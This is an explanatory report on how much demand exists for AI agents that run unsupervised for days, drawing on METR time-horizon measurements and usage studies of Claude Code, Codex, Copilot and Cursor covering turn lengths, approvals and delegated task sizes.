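# How much demand is there for AI agents that work alone for days?

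## What would count as demand for an agent that works alone for days?

An AI agent is an AI model that uses tools to take a series of actions towards a task someone has given it. A chatbot answers in text, while an agent can also run code, open and change files, operate other companies' software and send messages. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, uses much the same definition in *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study of how people use its agents. AI companies now sell agents that they say can run for days or weeks, but a model's ability to work that long doesn't show that buyers want it to.

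The second matter affects an argument about AI risk. Some people expect markets to reward agents that keep working on a task despite obstacles and delays, and they expect this to push AI towards pursuing goals coherently. If buyers mostly pay for short, supervised work, that push is too weak to support the argument.

### One task, three clocks

Suppose a company wants to move its invoicing program's records from an old database to a new one. On Monday at nine an engineer gives the job to an agent. The agent works for an hour and a half, finds duplicate customer entries, and stops to ask which to keep. The engineer answers on Tuesday at nine. The agent then works for two hours, builds and tests the new database, and stops again to ask permission to switch the live program over. A manager gives permission on Wednesday at four in the afternoon, and the agent finishes the job half an hour later.

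A turn is the stretch of work between a human input and the agent's next stop. There were three turns here, and together they make up one session, a connected series of turns between one user and one agent. The harness is the ordinary software around the model. It gives the model its tools, stores its notes, restarts it after a crash and enforces limits, such as a ban on touching live invoices. The engineer and the manager were humans in the loop, meaning people who must approve the agent's actions, or can correct them, while the work is under way. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, requires the user to approve every action by default. A run is unsupervised only if nobody approves, corrects or redirects it before it ends. It still counts as unsupervised if someone checks the result afterwards.

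Suppose an agent does a job that would take a skilled engineer three working days, or 24 hours of work. Those 24 hours are the job's human-equivalent time. The agent spends four hours computing and using tools, which is its active time. The elapsed time, from the first instruction to the end, is 55 and a half hours, and the agent spends nearly all of it waiting for somebody to come back to their desk. These proportions are plausible. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, reports in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete, partly because they take fewer actions and look up fewer things.

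So "three days" can describe very different things, as some variations on the example show.

| Claim | Human-equivalent time | Active time | Elapsed time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A task that takes a person three days: moving the database | 24 working hours | 4 hours | 55.5 hours |
| A run of three days: the agent rewrites the whole invoicing program without a break | Perhaps months, or very little if it goes round in circles | 72 hours | 72 hours |
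| An agent deployed for three days: it wakes every hour and spends two minutes looking for failed payments | A few hours | 2.4 hours | 72 hours |

All three tasks took days from start to finish, if the hourly checks are generously counted as one task, but only the rewrite involved days of active work. The database move also had supervision, since people stepped in twice.

A fleet, meaning many agents working at once, further complicates the count. Seventy-two agents that each work for an hour add up to three days of active time, though none ran for longer than an hour. METR distinguishes long tasks from collections of short ones by whether the work splits easily into independent pieces, so it counts a thousand one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times. Its typical long task is more like debugging a complicated system, where each repair uncovers new faults that make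 sense only to someone who remembers what they already tried.

Industry claims often don't say how they measure time, or they measure it differently from how a reader would assume. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that the company had built an automated "research intern" that can carry out well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. This measures the time a human would need, and in the same sentence OpenAI specifies that the system works under human direction. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'*, reported the company's statement that its agents do three days' work for every day its human researchers do. That ratio compares amounts of work, and many agents each doing ten-minute tasks could produce it.

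The clocks can also move in opposite directions. OpenAI reported that its GPT-6 Astra model scored 72.6% on a test of computer use at about 40 minutes per task, in simulated timings, compared with 65.7% at about 75 minutes for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI advertised the higher score in roughly half the time as an improvement. The company with the old database wants a working new one and gains nothing from a longer run. If next year's model takes forty minutes to do what this year's does in four hours, demand for the result can rise while runs get shorter.

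### What current models can do, on the human clock

The best-known measure of how much an agent can take on uses human-equivalent time. Kwa, Ziegler and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, introduced it for METR under the name "time horizon". METR pays skilled professionals to do a set of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times as each task's length. It then runs an agent on every task six times and fits a curve that relates the chance of success to the task's length. In its simplest form the curve is

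P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where t is the time a person needs, β sets how steeply success falls off as tasks get longer, and h is the 50% time horizon. For a task exactly as long as the horizon, t/h is 1 and the chance is one half. An agent with a horizon of 12 hours would face the 24-hour database move at t/h = 2, so the curve gives it less than an even chance, and one chance in three if β happens to be 1.

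An agent with an even chance of success overall may still succeed every time on some tasks and fail every time on others. GPT-5 had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of roughly that length, METR found that it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and gave mixed results on the rest.

In early 2025 the best models had horizons of under two hours. METR added Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026 and estimated its horizon at about 12 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, declined to take that number literally in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), because the 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. The estimate was imprecise because METR had too few long tasks. Of the 228 tasks in the suite that METR (2026) described in January, 31 take people eight hours or more, and METR had measured human times for only five of those. In May,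 METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable on this suite.

Models have improved since. METR (2026) judged Claude Mythos 5.2, which it tested in September, to be substantially better than the earlier Fable 5.1 on tasks whose results software can check. The strongest models have therefore probably passed two working days on METR's scale, but the January suite cannot measure how far past. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, whose title also describes these capabilities as "getting harder to measure". According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update adds more open-ended tasks and tasks that would take people far longer.

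Even below 16 hours, time horizons are a somewhat inexact measure. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, recomputed them without assuming that difficulty for an AI rises evenly with the logarithm of human time. Difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes, so extending a horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that the estimated growth rate changes little when the human times are treated differently, but that the horizons themselves could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. For Opus 4.6, that would mean a horizon anywhere from about 5 to 28 hours.

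More importantly for a buyer, the scale does not measure how long an agent runs, and it does not cover most paid work. The first answer in METR's FAQ is that "time horizon" does not mean the length of time an agent can act autonomously. The tasks are self-contained, with clear criteria for success, and the people METR times start without prior context, like a contractor on the first day. An engineer who has maintained the invoicing program for six years would be faster and would know about the duplicated customers.

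Results from ordinary work are much lower. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reported in November that agents inside OpenAI finished 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without human help. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on actual tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the group's standard for an employee. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares the length of task that agents complete 80% of the time inside OpenAI and Google with the length METR's scale would predict, and finds the actual length shorter by a factor of 33 at OpenAI and 41 at Google. Those multiples should be treated with some caution because the predictions are extrapolated from a broader index of model ability, not measured by METR. The direction of the gap is hard to dispute, though, and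 METR itself found that agents did worse on messier tasks.

### Demand at a price

Demand for a product is how much of it buyers are willing to pay for at a given price, so none of the above is demand yet. For agents, the definition should also specify how reliable the agent is and what legal risk the buyer takes on by using it.

Some made-up prices for the database move show why. Suppose an engineer's time costs $100 an hour and the job costs $2,400 by hand. With an agent, it costs $100 in computing plus two hours of people's time for questions and approvals, or $300 in all. Leaving the people out saves $200. But suppose an agent on its own has a one-in-ten chance of corrupting the invoices, a person in the loop would catch the mistake, and repairs cost $10,000. The unsupervised run then has an expected cost of $100 + 0.1 × $10,000 = $1,100, so the company buys the agent and keeps people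 involved. The unsupervised run becomes cheaper only when the chance of corruption drops below 2%, and a law requiring a person to sign off would rule it out however reliable the agent was.

Revealed demand is the demand people show by what they use and pay for under present conditions. This company shows revealed demand for agents, but none for unsupervised ones. It also has latent demand for unsupervised agents, which would appear if a barrier such as unreliability, price or law went away.

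Latent demand is the harder of the two to measure, because nobody can observe it directly. Anthropic uses the term "deployment overhang" for the gap between the autonomy models can handle and the autonomy users give them. That gap may reflect latent demand, or customers may already have what they want. A better test is how buyers respond when a barrier falls. For example, if they stop supervising agents once the agents become more reliable, the demand was already there.

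The example also shows that removing the person may save little more. Using an agent at all saved the company $2,100 of a possible $2,300. Demand for unsupervised work comes from wanting to save people's attention, so it will be strongest where that attention is expensive or where waiting for approval delays the whole job.

Direct evidence of demand for an agent that works alone for days would therefore be a buyer paying for a single connected task that takes more than 24 hours of active time with nobody steering, and later paying for another. The buyer would also need to have had the option of getting the work done in shorter or supervised pieces. Very little of the available evidence comes close to this.

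### Which evidence counts for most

Payment is the strongest evidence of demand, because a buyer who pays has given up something else. But invoices seldom show how long an agent worked, and a monthly subscription covers both two-minute errands and two-day runs. Udinmwen reports that top researchers at OpenAI run up as much as $23,000 a day in computing costs for coding agents, which could come from one enormous run or several hundred small ones. The researchers also don't pay the bill themselves. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) notes that OpenAI sets no limit on how much AI its staff use, so their habits show what people do with agents when an extra hour costs them nothing.

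Usage records, the next kind of evidence, show what people do, and the good ones distinguish the size of a task from the time an agent spends on it. In their study of OpenAI's Codex agent, Johnston and colleagues separately measure how long each request would take a person, how long the agents run and how many run at once. They found that the share of individual users who handed over at least one task of more than eight human hours, as estimated by an automated classifier, grew nearly tenfold in the first half of 2026. This is evidence that people want to delegate large tasks, but it doesn't show how long the agents ran or whether the work was any good.

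Records also have gaps, and if very long runs are common anywhere, they could well be in those gaps. A later study by Anthropic covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from some 235,000 people, but only interactive ones, so it would not include an agent that a timer starts at midnight. For agents that customers build on top of its models, Anthropic sees single actions and cannot reliably join them into sessions.

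Deployment studies, in which researchers look closely at how particular organisations use agents, can provide details that are missing from logs, such as who reads the output and what happens when it is wrong. They are weaker evidence than usage records for the size of demand because they cover few organisations, often ones that volunteered or had a success to report. Surveys of intentions are weaker still, because a manager can say that the firm plans to use autonomous agents next year without committing any money, and has probably not considered the cost.

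Sellers' announcements are the weakest evidence of demand. A company that advertises week-long runs expects the claim to attract customers, and its agent may have managed such a run once, under conditions the company chose. An announcement can therefore be decent evidence of capability, but it is almost no evidence of how many customers have tried a week-long run or paid for a second.

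## How long do agents run before a person steps in?

Agents usually run for about a minute before a person steps in. In four sets of usage records, covering millions of people in total, the median turn of a coding agent lasts between 20 seconds and a little over a minute. Hour-long turns appear only among the longest 0.1%. But the records mostly cover people sitting at a keyboard, which leaves a large gap, because agents that work for days are more likely to run unattended.

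Nearly all of this evidence comes from programming. Software engineering accounts for almost half of agents' actions through Anthropic's API, which other companies use to build on its models, and no other field exceeds a few percent.

### The ordinary turn

Anthropic timed turns in Claude Code for its February 2026 study of agent autonomy, counting a user's interruption as the end of a turn. The median turn took around 45 seconds and stayed between 40 and 55 seconds over several months. Anthropic's explanation is that the product was quickly gaining new users, who give an agent less freedom.

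Even 45 seconds may overstate how long the agent worked alone, because approving an action doesn't end a turn. Someone watching the screen can approve a dozen actions during a ten-minute turn.

A much larger set of records, from a different product, shows a similar result. *Agentic Coding in the Wild* (Liu, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) analysed a sample of American traffic from the coding agent in Microsoft's GitHub Copilot. The sample contains 95.1 million turns by 3.2 million people over one week in June 2026. The median turn took 63 seconds, and nine in ten took less than about six and a half minutes.

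Sessions lasted longer, mostly because people took time to give the agent its next instruction after it had finished. One Copilot session in ten lasted about three hours or more, but in a typical session with several turns, the time between turns made up 80% of the total. *TraceLab* (2026), which analyses Claude Code and Codex sessions, found that long sessions contain many human messages. The average session had more than nine requests from the user, and the busiest 1% had at least 137. Each request led on average to 11 tool calls, which are single actions such as opening a file or running a command.

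*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions from programmers who work on public code and had chosen to publish their logs. About 69% of the sessions used Claude Code, and in those the median turn took 20 seconds. These programmers may not be typical, because they are early adopters and about 16% of the sessions come from the company that makes the logging tool. Between January and September 2026, the share of sessions in which the agent wrote practically all of the code that people kept rose from under 20% to over 50%. The median turn hardly changed, so people gave the agent more of the work without leaving it alone for longer.

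The fourth source, Jellyfish Research's *AI Agent Autonomy*, uses Claude Code records from companies that track their engineering teams with Jellyfish's software. Its median turn length is one minute, which is the shortest its method can record because it adds a minute to every duration. The real median is probably lower.

The table gives the median turn length, the 90th percentile (nine in ten turns are shorter), and the 99.9th percentile (one in a thousand is longer).

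| Records | Period | Median turn | 90th percentile | 99.9th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude Code | October 2025 to February 2026 | About 45 seconds | – | From under 25 minutes to over 45 |
| Jellyfish Research, Claude Code | Spring 2026 | 1 minute or less | – | 94 minutes, idle time included |
| Liu and colleagues, GitHub Copilot | One week in June 2026 | 63 seconds | 6.5 minutes | – |
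| Baumann and colleagues, Claude Code | January to September 2026 | About 20 seconds | Under 1.5 minutes | 55 minutes |

### One turn in a thousand

The median is a poor guide to demand for long runs, because a few very ambitious ones would barely change it. Anthropic therefore focused on the 99.9th percentile of run length, which rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026. The increase was steady, with no jumps when new models came out. Anthropic interpreted this as a sign that better models were only part of the cause, and that people were also learning to trust the tool and giving it harder jobs. It cites the increase as part of its evidence for a "deployment overhang".

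The figure then fell to about 42 minutes by the time the study appeared. Anthropic suggests that the number of users had doubled between January and mid-February, which changed the mix of users, and that people returning from holiday had switched from hobby projects to narrower tasks at work. The newsletter Latent Space interprets the same chart as showing a recovery after Claude Opus 4.6 was released.

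Later records don't show a steady climb. Baumann and colleagues found that the longest turns went up and down between January and September, with a figure of 55 minutes for the whole period. At Jellyfish's client companies, the 99.9th percentile stayed between 70 and 100 minutes with Opus 4.6. It passed 150 minutes when people first tried Opus 4.7, then settled near 90 by late April. People seem to have experimented with the new model, then returned to roughly their old habits. Models improved a great deal over these months, but faster work also shortens turns, so people may have given agents more ambitious tasks even though turns didn't get longer overall.

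Some of the longest turns also contain very little work. In a small sample of these turns that Jellyfish examined, one agent ran for over three hours because it was waiting for an automated build to finish. Another ran a scheduled check every ten minutes and produced nothing. In the Copilot records, about 9% of turns fell into a cycle of failed commands and retries. These turns made a median of 36 calls to the model, several times the usual number. Failed commands can also hang. The slowest 5% of failed terminal commands took at least 48 times as long as the slowest 5% of successful ones.

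Jellyfish argues that long turns are nevertheless more productive. The longest 0.1% of turns averaged 0.404 commits (saved sets of changes to the code), about twenty times the 0.020 averaged by turns below the 90th percentile in length. But the longest turns lasted at least 94 minutes and most of the shorter ones lasted about a minute, so the longest turns produced fewer commits per minute. The 0.404 average also implies that at least about 60% of the longest turns ended without a commit, though some of those may have done other useful work, such as finding the cause of a fault.

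Although most Copilot turns are short, the longest tenth account for at least two thirds of the agents' total running time. The mean turn took 396 seconds, slightly more than the 90th percentile of 392. Even if every turn in the shorter 90% had been as long as the published percentiles allow, those turns would together make up only a third of the total.

Percentiles can also hide a small number of extreme cases. If one Copilot turn in a million had lasted for days, there would have been about 95 such turns that week, and none of the published figures would be different.

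### Approvals, interruptions and questions

According to Anthropic, Claude Code users with fewer than 50 sessions turn on full automatic approval in roughly 20% of their sessions. By 750 sessions, the share rises to over 40%.

The same people interrupt more as they gain experience. Users with about ten sessions interrupt Claude in 5% of turns, and experienced users in around 9%. Anthropic thinks they move from checking each step beforehand to watching and stepping in when something looks wrong, though it adds that they may simply be attempting harder tasks. Either way, automatic approval is weak evidence that someone has walked away, because a person who interrupts 9% of turns, when most turns last less than a minute, is probably still at the desk.

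Anthropic also had Claude sort half a million completed turns and half a million interruptions by their cause. The commonest reasons were these:

| Why Claude stopped | Share | Why people interrupted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| To offer a choice between approaches | 35% | To supply missing context or a correction | 32% |
| To collect diagnostic information or test results | 21% | Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much | 17% |
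| To clarify a vague request | 13% | They had enough help to carry on alone | 7% |
| To ask for passwords or access | 12% | They wanted to do the next step themselves | 7% |
| To get approval before acting | 11% | They had changed what they wanted | 5% |

A more capable agent could avoid some of these stops, perhaps by running the diagnostics itself or making a better guess at what a vague request means. But it can't give itself a password, and stops for access or approval make up 23% of the total. It could settle some choices between approaches because they have a right answer, but others depend on what the program's owner prefers. Claude also asks for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, so it asks most often on jobs big enough to take days.

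However, there is some evidence that agents need less human intervention as they improve. Between August and December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on Anthropic staff's hardest tasks doubled, while staff interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session.

In the sessions that Baumann and colleagues collected, users interrupted in 4.5% of turns and the agent asked for clarification in only 3%, much less often than Anthropic's study suggests. Part of the gap may arise because Baumann and colleagues appear to count uses of Claude Code's dedicated question tool, which would miss a question typed at the end of an ordinary reply. Users often interrupted when the agent presented a finished plan and asked to begin, because they wanted to change the plan before the agent acted on it. This step makes up 0.1% of all tool calls but was the last call in 14.7% of interrupted turns.

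Far more often, users waited for the turn to end and then corrected the agent, rejected its work or reported a failure. They did this after about 46% of prompts. That figure comes from an AI classifier that agreed with human judges on 79% of test cases, so the true rate could be quite different. The rate was about the same in sessions where the agent wrote all the code. Programmers who object this often have a good reason to keep tasks short, because a misunderstanding that wastes 20 seconds in a typical turn could waste a weekend in a long one.

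Cursor's coding tool includes agents that work on remote servers while the user does something else, and its figures show a similar pattern. In June 2026, about a third of single-turn conversations with these agents led to a pull request, which is a proposed change to a shared program. Over four in five conversations with 12 or more turns did. Part of the difference is because people drop hopeless tasks early. Still, even with agents built to work in the background, conversations are most likely to produce a pull request when a person keeps coming back.

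### Seventy-one hours of work in one day

In the Codex study by Johnston and colleagues, the median OpenAI employee who used Codex on 11 June 2026 had it running for 2.5 hours that day. For employees at the 99th percentile, the recent daily total was about 71 hours, up nearly 88% since 7 April.

The figure of 71 hours in one day is the total running time of every turn a person started that day, with overlapping turns each counted in full. Three agents running around the clock would produce about that total, as would nine agents running for eight hours.

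A single 71-hour run from Thursday to Sunday would also count entirely towards Thursday, because Johnston and colleagues date each turn by when it began. They infer that the heaviest users have several agents running at any given hour. That must be true of anyone who reaches 71 hours *every* day, because starting three days' worth of agent work each day means running about three agents at any moment on average, however long each turn is. But the 71-hour figure is a percentile, and different people can be at that percentile on different days. If 1% of the staff launched a three-day run on Monday, another 1% on Tuesday and so on, the chart would look much the same.

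Parallel work is a likelier explanation for the top 1%'s 71 hours than single runs lasting days. For each user, the study records the largest number of Codex turns that overlapped at any point in a week. Only 10.7% of OpenAI's users never had more than one running at once, and 28.6% had five or more at some point. The top 1% presumably go well above five. They could reach 71 hours with five agents running for a little over 14 hours each, or with ten running for about seven hours each.

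This isn't certain, because an overlap of 30 seconds is enough to count, and a person who briefly had five agents open may not have kept them busy all day. The daily total could well include some multi-day runs, but confirming that would require the lengths of individual turns.

The study's way of measuring time may also understate how long agents run. It counts pauses of up to 30 minutes as active time and removes longer ones, mostly to exclude periods when Codex is waiting for its user. But if an agent started an experiment, waited nine hours for the result and then carried on, this method would remove those nine hours too. A three-day run spent mostly waiting for a computer could be recorded as an hour or two.

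Outside OpenAI, people use Codex much less intensively. The median user runs it only now and then during the day. Between April and June, the 99th percentile of daily running time grew by roughly 25% among people with company accounts and by about 50% among those with personal ones. About two thirds of each group (67.4% and 63.9%) never ran two agents at once in the week of the study, and most of the rest never ran more than two. OpenAI's employees know the product unusually well, and their use may be an early sign of how others will use it, but this is uncertain because they use it for free.

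### Large requests and heavy users

People are clearly giving Codex bigger jobs, at least some of the time. The number of users who delegate more than eight hours of human work has grown nearly tenfold since the start of the year, but from a very low level. Among the personal users whom Johnston and colleagues sampled, 2.1% made at least one request of that size in December 2025, and 25.6% did in May 2026. Between those two months, the share who made at least one request of an hour or more rose from 35.4% to 70.2%.

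These are shares of users, so heavier use raises them even if the typical request stays the same. If each request has a chance p of being that large, someone who makes n requests has a chance of 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ of making at least one. If p is 0.5%, that chance is about 2% for four requests a month and about 26% for 59. More frequent use could therefore explain the whole rise, but that is an extreme case, and part of the rise probably comes from users attempting larger tasks.

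The time estimates, which come from an AI model, are also rough. To check them, the researchers had the model estimate times for 1,000 problems from a programming contest site. Its estimates had a correlation of 0.65 with the average time of the five fastest human solvers. That is good enough to tell easy problems from hard ones, but contest puzzles are a weak test of whether the model can recognise tasks that take a full day.

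A large request doesn't necessarily mean the user is away for long, either. The first message in a Codex conversation was more than twice as likely as the fourth to ask for work that would take a person over an hour. People tend to start with a large request and then send smaller corrections, which fits the short turns in the other records.

In the four weeks before 11 June, fewer than 1% of OpenAI's active personal users used Codex, but it produced 16.5% of the group's output tokens, the chunks of text that a model writes. If the share of users was exactly 1%, that 1% generated 16.5% of the tokens through Codex, while each 1% of ChatGPT users generated only about 0.8% in conversation, because the remaining 83.5% was spread over nearly everyone. The average Codex user therefore generated about twenty times as many tokens with Codex as the average ChatGPT user did in conversation, and somewhat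 more if the true share was well below 1%.

The same pattern appears among people who already use a coding tool. The top 10% of Cursor's users consume nearly two thirds of all tokens. Heavier users differ most clearly from lighter ones in how often they run agents in parallel. In Cursor's most engaged group, 86.6% of users started a conversation while another agent was still running, compared with 25.2% of users between the median and the 90th percentile. By running agents in parallel, a user can consume a very large number of tokens without any one agent running for long.

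### Runs without a person at the keyboard

Anthropic's figures on turn length and OpenAI's on running time both leave out non-interactive use, in which a timer, a script that works through a list of jobs, or another program starts the agent and nobody is waiting for an answer. The independent records don't fill this gap, because Baumann and colleagues filtered out sessions that seemed to come from bots, the Copilot sample comes from agents inside two code editors, and Jellyfish did not separate interactive runs from automated ones.

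In Anthropic's sample of nearly a million tool calls from its API, about 73% appeared to have a human in the loop. Claude classified each call from the surrounding text. Anthropic's checks found that Claude sometimes identified human involvement where there was none but rarely missed it where it existed, so the true share is probably lower. The share classified as having a human in the loop was 87% for the simplest tasks and 67% for the most complex.

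An agent that acts without a person isn't necessarily doing a long task, though. The most autonomous groups of actions included routine system health checks, automatic meeting reminders, and watching an inbox for urgent messages. Each is a small job that an agent may repeat indefinitely.

OpenClaw, an open-source agent that people can leave running on their own computers, shows the same difference. Its harness wakes it on a schedule with automatic messages called heartbeats. *TraceDance* (2026), which builds tests from recorded agent sessions, found that people wrote only 30.8% of the messages sent to OpenClaw, compared with 74.8% for Claude Code. The harness wrote the rest. But OpenClaw made only about seven tool calls per human message, compared with about nine for Claude Code, which suggests that the automatic messages don't usually lead to long stretches of independent work. These are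 averages from one collection of sessions, which could still include a few very long runs.

GitHub's cloud agent, which runs on GitHub's servers instead of the user's computer, might also do unattended work. *AgentLogs* (2026) records what started each session in a large collection that runs to September 2026. Most sessions began when a person did something specific, such as mentioning the agent in a comment, assigning it a problem or typing a request. Failed automatic checks started 1.9% of sessions, alerts about security or quality started 0.3%, and rare triggers, including schedules, started 0.1%. Another 10.8% came through the API, GitHub's chat or connected services such as Slack, and some of those may also have been automatic.

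The biggest gap in the evidence is from companies that build their own agents on a provider's API and start them from their own software. These companies can see exactly how long their agents run, but they have little reason to publish the figure unless it is impressive.

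## How large are the tasks people hand over, and who makes the decisions?

The average task that people bring to Claude's chat product would take a person about three hours. In Claude Code, people make most decisions about what to do, and the agent makes most decisions about how to do it. But an agent can make dozens of decisions in a few minutes, so people can hand over many decisions without leaving it alone for long.

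Most of this evidence comes from the Anthropic Economic Index, a series of reports on what people use Claude for.

### How the Index works

For its January report, Anthropic (2026) took random samples of a million chat conversations and a million API records from one week in November 2025. Claude read each one and answered the same questions about it, such as how long the task would take a person without AI, how much the user left Claude to decide, and whether the task succeeded. Claude also matched each one to an entry in O*NET, a US government database of the tasks that make up each occupation. The most common entry was correcting errors in software, which accounted for 6% of chat conversations and about 10% of API records. The June report samples continuously instead of from a single week, and also covers Claude Code and Cowork, Anthropic's agent for general office work.

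Claude's answers are rough. Anthropic compared some of them with a human researcher's answers on a small set of chats, and trusts them to show the direction of a difference but not its exact size. According to Anthropic's *Enabling independent research*, which describes a pilot that let three outside groups study Claude usage, METR found that Claude's time estimates correlated with the times developers had taken in an earlier study. But the same approach can give a very wide range. METR's *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026) applied it to 5,305 Claude Code transcripts from seven METR staff and estimated that the agent made their tasks 1.5 to 13 times faster.

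### "Automated" and "autonomous"

The Index sorts conversations into five patterns and counts two of them as automation. In a "directive" conversation, the user hands over a task with little back-and-forth. In a "feedback loop", the user has Claude do the task and sends back corrections as needed. The other three patterns, which Anthropic calls augmentation, are learning about a subject, working through a task together, and asking Claude to check the user's own work. Someone who asks Claude to edit an email and then asks for a more casual version therefore counts as automating, even though they reviewed and corrected the work.

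Autonomy is a separate score, from 1 to 5, for how much decision-making the user leaves to Claude. Anthropic gives the example of a request to translate a paragraph into French, which is highly automated because one instruction is enough, but low in autonomy because Claude has little to decide.

Neither score measures time. Chat requests about software averaged about 3.5 for autonomy in the January report, yet Claude estimated that a user working with AI would finish one in about 16 minutes. By contrast, the invoicing company's hourly check for failed payments can run for three days without anyone watching, but it makes almost no decisions. A high autonomy score is evidence that people trust an agent's judgement on a task. Finding out whether they leave it alone for days would require knowing how long it ran and what they did in the meantime.

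### Longer tasks fail more often

The January report compares chat with the API:

| Claude's estimates, November 2025 | Chat | API |
|---|---|---|
| Average time a person would need alone | 3.1 hours | 1.7 hours |
| Average time for a person with AI | 15 minutes | 5 minutes |
| Tasks that succeeded | 67% | 49% |
| Directive requests | 32% | 64% |
| Task length at which success falls to 50% | About 19 hours, by extrapolation | 3.5 hours |

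On the API, Claude's success rate fell from around 60% for tasks of less than an hour to roughly 45% for tasks of five hours or more. In chat, it fell much more slowly. Anthropic suggests this is because a conversation breaks a big job into smaller steps, and the user can correct Claude after each one. If that is right, supervision is part of what makes large tasks worth handing over, and removing it would lower the success rate.

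However, the comparison is weak. Each API record contains a single prompt and response, sometimes from the middle of a longer exchange, so Claude's assessment may cover only a fragment of a task that later succeeded. Companies that build software on the API also choose tasks that suit automation, while people in chat can bring something vague and work it out along the way. Finally, the figures are averages for O*NET entries, so individual jobs within a "five-hour task" could be much shorter or longer than five hours.

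The success rates also predate Claude Opus 4.5. Better models may not change these rates much, even if they can do far more, because users may give them harder tasks.

### Coding moves to the API

In its March report on a week in February, Anthropic (2026) describes coding as moving from chat to "more automated workflows" on the API. From August 2025 to that week, the share of tasks related to computing and mathematics rose by 14% on the API and fell by 18% in chat.

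This may not be a move towards unsupervised work, because Claude Code makes up a large part of the API sample and its users typically return after less than a minute. The share of API use that counts as automated also fell sharply between the two reports. The growth of Claude Code is a plausible reason, since its users go back and forth with the agent, while a program that processes invoices doesn't.

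Claude Code also splits each job into smaller API calls, and the Index labels those calls as separate tasks. A three-day run would therefore appear as many small tasks, so the API figures wouldn't show whether such runs are common.

Some of the growth looks more like unattended work. Two kinds of API workflow at least doubled their share between November and February. One was sales outreach, such as researching potential customers and drafting emails to them. The other was monitoring financial markets, proposing investments and keeping traders informed. But each email or market update is still a small task.

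The March report also compares people who signed up at least six months earlier with newer users. The longer-standing users' conversations were about five percentage points more likely to succeed. The gap was about three points when Anthropic compared people doing the same kind of task, and about four when it also adjusted for model, country and type of use.

These experienced users were more likely to work through a task with Claude and less likely to hand it over with a single instruction. The result counts against Anthropic's suggestion, made a year earlier, that experienced users might automate more. It doesn't prove that practice makes people more collaborative, because people who got poor results may have quit before six months.

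### Thirteen rounds or one prompt

In June, Anthropic compared how much people let Claude decide in different products. Claude's average autonomy score was 0.37 points higher in Claude Code than in chat and Cowork. About two thirds of the difference came from people leaving more decisions to Claude on the same tasks, and the rest came from a different mix of tasks.

The median chat or Cowork conversation that produced a blog post or article had 13 rounds of back-and-forth, while the median Claude Code session that produced one had a single human prompt.

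Claude Code users choose Anthropic's strongest models far more often, but that explains only part of the gap in autonomy. Among conversations that used Sonnet, a cheaper model, autonomy was still 0.26 points higher in Claude Code. Anthropic concludes that the product probably matters more than the model. The users may differ too, since someone who writes blog posts with a coding agent might already have a template and a folder of notes for it to use.

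The blog posts are good evidence that some people will give up many chances to steer an agent when a product makes that easy. But an agent can probably draft a blog post in minutes. The user avoids having to attend to 12 more rounds, and may still read the draft carefully before publishing it.

People don't seem to be less involved when the work is more valuable, at least in chat and Cowork. Anthropic matched work conversations to occupations and compared the best-paid third with the worst-paid third. The best-paid third used 2.07 times as many tokens, with 1.34 times as much output from Claude per turn and 1.53 times as many turns from the user. If people mainly wanted to leave highly paid work to Claude, we would expect them to take fewer turns in those conversations.

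This comparison leaves out Claude Code, and people who want to hand over a whole job may already have switched to it. The wages are also those of the occupation that usually does the task, and the user may earn much more or less.

Anthropic last updated its Index page on 26 June. By early December, its economists had published other studies but no newer Index report, so the Index doesn't yet cover how people use models released since the June report.

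### Who plans and who executes

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) examines who made the decisions in about 400,000 interactive Claude Code sessions. Claude listed the meaningful decisions in each session and judged whether the user or the agent had made them. Planning decisions covered what to do, which approach to take and what would count as finished. Execution decisions included which files to change, what code to write and which commands to run. On average, users made about 70% of the planning decisions and 20% of the execution decisions.

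In the database move, the engineer would make the planning decision about which duplicate customer records to keep, and the agent would decide most details of the code that merged them. The agent could make many of these coding decisions in a morning and still have to wait days for the engineer's answer.

People also give the agent more valuable work than they used to. Anthropic estimated what each session's task would cost on a freelance marketplace and found that the average rose by 27% between October 2025 and April 2026. These estimates are rough, but they rose within most kinds of work, so a change in the mix of tasks can't fully explain the increase.

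A typical session had about four turns, and each prompt led to about ten actions by the agent. The agent took about eight actions per prompt when users made over 80% of the execution decisions, and only about twice as many (16) when Claude made over 80% of the planning decisions. Some prompts led to more than 100 actions, but even those runs would take far less than days unless some of the actions were very slow.

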